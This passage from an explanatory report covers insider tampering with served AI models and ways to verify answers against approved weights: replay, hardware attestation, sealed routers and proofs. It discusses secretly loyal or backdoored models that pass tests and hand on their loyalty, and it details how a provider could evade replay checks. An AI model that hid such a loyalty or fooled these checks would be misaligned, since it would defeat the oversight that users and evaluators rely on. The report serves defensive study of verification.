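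There is no publicly known case of an insider secretly replacing the model that a company had promised its users. Among incidents at the serving stage, the Grok episodes come closest, but they involved changes to the model's instructions. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but this was alleged eavesdropping, not tampering with a model. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* adds that first examinations found no evidence that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The lack of known swaps offers little reassurance, because outsiders would not notice a competent one.

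### The argument about secretly loyal models

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes the worst use of such access. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Once AI systems do that work, the helpers' consent no longer matters, and power depends on whom the systems obey. The leaders of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it passed every test. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on this loyalty until an army or a government relied on systems loyal to a few people.

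Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on training. Changing the model after its review would be easier in one respect, because the conspirators would not have to fool the reviewers. They could submit an ordinary model for testing, then route one ministry's account to the model loyal to them.

One objection is that nobody has shown a model with a loyalty of this kind. Anthropic's sleeper agents responded to a fixed trigger with a fixed behaviour, whereas a loyal model would have to judge when to act. Grok's remarks about South Africa show how easily people notice a crude instruction. However, somebody who controls the routing could use a less skilled model, because only the target would ever talk to it.

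Another objection is that too many people would have to know, because a second large model needs its own servers, which appear in budgets and on monitoring screens. The methods in Fable 5's system card weaken this objection, because a developer can alter the answers to chosen requests by changing a prompt or making a small addition to the model it already runs. Fewer people may also be reading each change. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

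Auditors might also find the loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer does, and failed. This result is encouraging for audits with full access, but auditors examine only the checkpoint they are given and would learn nothing about a different one running on the servers.

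A company's leaders may not need a secret model, because they can set policy. The essay on Fable 5's safeguards argues that a well-controlled model would scheme on behalf of a lab with bad aims, though it does not accuse Anthropic of this. Public pressure reversed Anthropic's policy in a day, but only because the company had published it.

The coup scenario remains speculative because it depends on much more capable systems and on governments handing them power. The narrower claim, that a few insiders could change what chosen users receive, depends on neither. At xAI, a single employee changed the live prompt alone.

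### Two approvers and an outside record

A company can require two people to approve every change to the weights, the table of names, the routing rules and the prompt. Suppose that 20 people can each make such a change alone, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of abusing this power or having their credentials stolen. The chance that this happens with at least one of them in a given year is about 2%. If a change needs two of them, and the abuses and thefts are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

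A two-approval rule assumes that the approvals are independent, and they may not be. The LiteLLM attacker supplied both approvals alone, which would have been harder if each had required a separate physical key. A manager can also pressure a subordinate to approve. The software has to enforce the rule, so that servers reject any change without two approvals and nobody can bypass the review, as somebody did at xAI. On-call engineers still need a way to act fast when a service breaks, and a company can allow emergency changes if they expire after a few hours and alert people outside the team.

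Davidson and colleagues would add audits for secret loyalties and rules against misuse that also bind a project's own leaders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's insiders could not control all of those systems. Using several suppliers would limit the damage from a swap but would not help anyone detect it.

To make tampering easier to detect, a developer could record the checksum of each approved checkpoint, and every change to the table of names, in a transparency log with outside witnesses. An employee who suspected a swap could then compare the company's systems with a fixed record instead of relying on logs that a superior could edit. Publishing only checksums would keep the models secret, although competitors could still see when the company changed one.

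The log would still contain only what the company chose to declare, as xAI's repository did in July 2025. An insider could declare checkpoint 0417 but run 0422, unless the processors supplied evidence of which weights they had loaded.

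## Tying an answer to the approved weights

Auditors test resold models by judging from the wording of many answers which model probably wrote them. Stronger evidence would link a particular answer to a particular set of weights. Researchers have proposed three ways to get it: running the model again and comparing the results, having the processor sign a statement about what it loaded, and sending a mathematical proof of the computation along with the answer.

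### Running the model again

To check an answer by replay, a verifier runs the approved weights on the same prompt with the provider's settings and compares the output with the original answer. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the two texts should be identical.

The provider's and the verifier's texts often differ, even when both use identical software. Processors store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. The order in which a server adds its numbers depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is processing. Occasionally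 a tiny difference changes which token scores highest, and the two texts diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

The verifier can avoid this divergence by feeding the provider's text through the model in a single pass instead of generating its own answer. At each position, it checks which token the model would have chosen given the provider's text up to that point, so an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The pass also takes less processor time than generating the text, because the processor can handle all positions at once.

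At ordinary temperatures the model picks tokens partly at random. The random numbers come from a program that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. Many servers add a random number to the model's rating of each possible token,

score = model's rating + temperature × random number,

and output the token with the highest score. A verifier who has the seed can generate the same random numbers and should arrive at the same token. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

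Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's token scores below the verifier's own choice. Suppose the verifier scores "blue" at 5.20 and "grey" at 5.19. A provider whose rounding differs slightly might output "grey", and the gap is only 0.01. If the provider outputs "green", which scores 2.90, the gap is 2.30, and rounding rarely causes a gap that large. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest servers produce.

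The table shows how well this worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a wrongly configured server scores worse than a batch from a correctly configured one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the server did wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
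| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed its stored results for earlier tokens to 8 bits | 83.2% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

This model was the hardest of the three in the study to check, because honest servers with different chips already gave noticeably different results. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, it also caught the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. The study didn't test a completely different model, but that should produce larger gaps than a compressed copy of the right model.

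A provider might try to hide compression by adjusting the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model and lowered its temperature until its words were, on average, as unlikely as the genuine model's. A simpler test that measures only this average then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model because it compares individual word choices.

### Replay on public services

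In November 2025 the same researchers audited five public services that host Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which requires no seed. The answers from Groq and SiliconFlow fitted the precision each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The researchers then found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A verifier can therefore conclude from a large gap that something differs from the reference, but needs to investigate further to find out what.

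Checking is cheap because the verifier needs to replay only a sample, and ten thousand tokens cost a few cents at the usual prices of a few dollars per million. Suppose a provider sends 0.8% of requests to a wrong model, the share that Anthropic's router initially misdirected in August 2025. If replay detects every answer from the wrong model, checking 373 randomly chosen answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. In the earlier example, finding a fault of that size by scoring test tasks took about 140,000 tasks. Replay must also raise very few false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about four of the 373 answers, while only about three would come from the wrong model.

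Replay is worse at detecting a small change to a single answer. In honest runs of one model, Qwen3-8B, about one token in 100,000 had a gap above 4. If answers are 500 tokens long, roughly one honest answer in 200 would contain such a token. A gap of that size in one answer is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that somebody changed a word.

A dishonest provider can also evade detection by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero, a setting few customers use except for testing. To check ordinary requests, the customer needs to choose the seed and to know exactly how the provider turns it into random numbers. A provider that chose the seed itself could try many until the genuine model produced an answer the provider liked. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open models adopt a standard procedure for turning seeds into random numbers.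 They haven't tested replay on speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model in which a smaller model drafts the text and the larger one accepts or rejects each token.

### Consistent with the model, but perhaps not written by it

Some replay methods compare the model's internal numbers instead of its output. The provider saves a compressed sample of these numbers for each token and sends it with the answer. The verifier runs the same text through the approved weights and compares its own numbers with the provider's. This requires very little text, and the version by Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression of the model almost perfectly from two tokens, without a shared seed.

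A match shows only that the numbers are the ones the genuine model produces for that text. The provider could have produced the text some other way, then run the genuine model over it and sent the resulting numbers, and the verifier's check would still pass.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that this trick doesn't save a provider any money, because it has to run the full model anyway. That is a good answer for a provider who compresses models to cut costs, but it doesn't help against an attacker who wants one customer to receive one false answer, since a single extra pass takes almost no compute. Checking the tokens against a seed that the customer chose gives much better protection, because it leaves the provider hardly any freedom in its choice of words.

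A developer of a closed model could use replay to check its own service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification server with its own hardware and software, separate from the servers that answer customers. An intruder who controlled only the answering servers could not falsify its results. The researchers designed it to catch someone smuggling out a model's weights hidden in ordinary-looking answers, and estimate that it would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. It would also flag faults and swapped models. But the company would run both sets of servers, so an insider with access to both could still hide a swap, and customers would have to trust the company's report of the result.

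### Signed statements from the processor

With attestation, nobody has to run the model again. The model runs in protected hardware, a part of the computer whose memory even the machine's administrators can't read or change. The hardware hashes the program's code when the program starts. The user's software then sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns the hash and the number with a signature that only a genuine chip can make. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed response.

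The user has to trust the chip maker, such as Intel or NVIDIA. They also have to trust the code, because the signature shows which program is running but not whether it is any good. Most designs don't guarantee protection against physical attacks on the chip or attacks that infer secrets from its timing. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out protected hardware in their clouds.

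A hash of the code doesn't cover the weights unless the code also checks them. Even then, a program can check the right file and run the wrong one. It might verify the weight file's hash and then pass the file's name to the library that runs the model, which opens the file again. Someone who controls the storage can swap the file between the check and the second opening, as with the flaw in Hugging Face's Diffusers library.

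Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, close this gap by reading the file only once. Their program copies the bytes into protected memory, computes the hash there, and builds the model from the same copy. For comparison, they wrote a program that checks the file and then loads it by name, and they replaced the file after the check. They report that loading from the checked copy protects against this replacement. Putting the model on a read-only disk image whose hash the processor signs also works, because nobody can then change the file between the check and the load.

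Their approved list covers the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model) as well as the main weights. The approval must also specify the settings, because a program can load the correct adapter at zero strength, so that the file's hash matches but the adapter does nothing. Closed models need the same checks, since Anthropic could apply its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 without changing the main weights.

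Li and colleagues ran a small test with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, on an ordinary processor without graphics chips. In one run they started a modified program that still had the approved name, and in another they changed the startup settings. The user's software rejected both before it sent any secrets. On 400 dialogues, the service produced exactly the same tokens as the model did when it ran directly in the same protected environment, and it took about 1% longer. Both runs used the protected hardware, so this figure measures the slowdown from the service around the model but not from the hardware.

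In the experiment, the cloud platform reported that its security components were out of date, so the researchers had to set their checker to accept this. Under a strict policy, the user's software would have refused to connect. Users of any attested service may have to choose between accepting such a warning and going without the service.

### Models too large or too secret for a full check

Researchers disagree about whether protected hardware can hold the largest models. Duddu and He think running large models this way is practical, since some protected hardware now includes graphics processors. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that modern models exceed the protected memory of one machine, and that many kinds of AI chip lack reliable support. The answer probably depends on who runs the model. A company that rents one protected graphics server for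 a mid-sized open model can use attestation now, but a developer that spreads a much larger model over three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would find it harder.

Jin and colleagues combine replay with protected hardware so that customers can check a closed model without seeing its weights. The developer publishes a hash of the model and answers requests on its ordinary chips. For each answer, it saves the intermediate numbers at the boundaries between groups of layers and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer then picks a group of layers to check. Protected hardware on the developer's side loads only that group, compares the saved numbers with their hashes, recomputes the group and reports whether the results agree within rounding error. The developer must send the hashes before it learns which group the customer will pick.

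This saves memory but leaves detection to chance. A dishonest provider would try to cheat in only one group. If the model has 20 groups, one random check finds the bad group 5% of the time. If the provider cheats on every answer, 59 checks on different answers have a 95% chance of catching the provider. If it cheats on only one answer in 100, the customer needs about 6,000 checks for the same chance. Someone who tampered with one answer to one customer would probably not be caught unless that customer checked every group for that answer.

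### Sealed routers and attested services

The same hardware can also protect the text on its way to the model. Xie and colleagues built a router, AEGIS, to hide the text from the router's operator. Keys, accounts and billing stay on the operator's ordinary computer. The protected part of the router has a fixed list of providers' addresses, so the operator can't redirect a request to its own server.

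A small program on the user's computer checks the signed hash before it sends the prompt. According to Xie and colleagues, some attested routers already exist, but they run a larger service and let users verify it only after sending the prompt. The protected part of AEGIS has 851 lines of code, few enough for a user or their coding agent to read. The user can build the program from the source, compare the hashes, and confirm that the operator entered the same release in a transparency log. In a trial, two coding agents searched the code for ten planted flaws. One found eight and the other found all ten.

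The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting commands, changing package names, attacking only under certain conditions, and copying passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router, but none worked on AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator could still see the length and timing of messages and could refuse to deliver them.

A sealed router can't reveal that the provider itself used a different model, and it seals only one link. A developer who buys through a chain of resellers would need every router in the chain to be sealed, and Xie and colleagues leave linking attested routers to future work.

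Apple has used attestation for a whole service, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from Apple devices that need a larger model than the device can run. When it announced the service in June 2024, Apple said that devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running software listed in a public log, and that it would let researchers inspect that software. The device makes the check automatically, so its owner needs no technical knowledge. Apple's main aim was privacy, however, and this kind of check ties an answer to particular weights only if the log entry identifies the exact weights as well as the code.

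### Proving the computation

A mathematical proof that an answer came from the approved weights would remove the need to trust a chip maker, and the verifier wouldn't have to hold the weights or run the model. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that works like a hash but also lets the developer prove specific facts about them. The provider then sends a proof with each answer.

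The newest example relies on sum-check, a way to verify a long sum without adding it up. With the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, for instance, setting x and y each to 0 or 1 gives the four values 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the provider claims that they add up to 11.

1. The provider sends a formula for the total with x left open, 5x + 3. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, for which the formula gives 23. The provider must now show that f(4, y) adds up to 23 over y = 0 and y = 1. It sends 7y + 8, which gives 8 + 15 = 23.
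3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 10, for which that formula gives 78. It checks this against f(4, 10) = 8 + 30 + 40 = 78.

A provider who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula can match the true one for at most one value of x. The verifier chooses among about 2^255 values, so it would almost never pick that one. A sum over a million combinations takes 20 such rounds. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which the provider can express as sums of this kind. In the last step, the commitment lets the verifier check the value that depends on the weights without having them.

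Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, tested this on HND-32M, a small model with eight blocks, the groups of layers that a language model repeats. For one block and an input of eight tokens, the times were:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Provider produces the proof | 40.9 seconds |
| Verifier checks the proof | 0.207 seconds |
| Verifier reruns the block instead | 0.091 seconds |

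Checking the proof took more than twice as long as rerunning the block, and producing it took about 450 times as long. The verifier's only advantage was not having to store the weights. A second test used the twelve blocks of a 124-million-weight model, again with eight tokens. Proving took 1,093 seconds and checking took 2.8 seconds.

Between the two models, proving time per block grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, proving one pass over eight tokens would take about a day for a model with eight billion weights. Other systems are faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite one from 2025 that took about 44 minutes per token for the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. They also repeat an estimate that an older system would take about 41 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-weight version. In 2026, Jin and colleagues still judged such proofs impractical for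 large models.

The proofs by Liang and colleagues don't cover the whole model either. Ordinary language models use functions that take a lot of computation to prove, so the researchers used a special architecture that replaces most of them with multiplication and addition. Separate networks supply the remaining values, which the proof takes as given. The proof also omits the conversion of words into numbers at the start and the choice of the next token at the end. The verifier learns that the middle of the computation was done correctly, but has no proof that the chosen token came from it.

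The user must still trust whoever registered the model, and a second computer that does part of the checking must not collude with the provider. The provider also publishes the intermediate numbers for every block, and anyone who collected enough of them could solve equations to recover the weights used in the matrix multiplications. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret couldn't use the system in this form.

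### What the check compares with

Replay, attestation and proofs all compare a computation with a reference. If evaluators test checkpoint 0417 and nobody publishes its hash, the provider can correctly attest that it is running 0422, and the user cannot tell that the evaluators tested a different checkpoint. The evaluators should compute the hash themselves from the files they tested and enter it in a transparency log.

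The reference must also allow for conversion, which changes the bytes. Evaluators could test every converted copy, or the developer could convert the weights in protected hardware that signs the hashes of both the original and the result. Liang and colleagues have a registrar confirm the compressed model's hash, but they don't prove that the model behaves like the original. With replay, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. A small average gap over thousands of tokens doesn't show that a compressed copy will refuse the same dangerous requests as the model that passed the safety tests.

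Finally, the verifier has to be independent of the provider. An outside evaluator would need a copy of a closed model's weights, or access to them in protected hardware, to replay its answers. With attestation, the user's software makes the comparison. If the provider also wrote that software, it could change both the server and the check. Apple makes the phone as well as the server, so the independent check on Private Cloud Compute comes from researchers who examine the published software.

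Users of open models can replay answers at temperature zero today, or run the model themselves in rented protected hardware. Ordinary users of closed models can't replay answers because they don't have the weights. They can't use proofs either, because nobody can yet produce them for a whole large model at a reasonable cost. They can use attestation only if the company running the model offers it, and attestation identifies the reviewed model only if somebody has published that model's hash for comparison.
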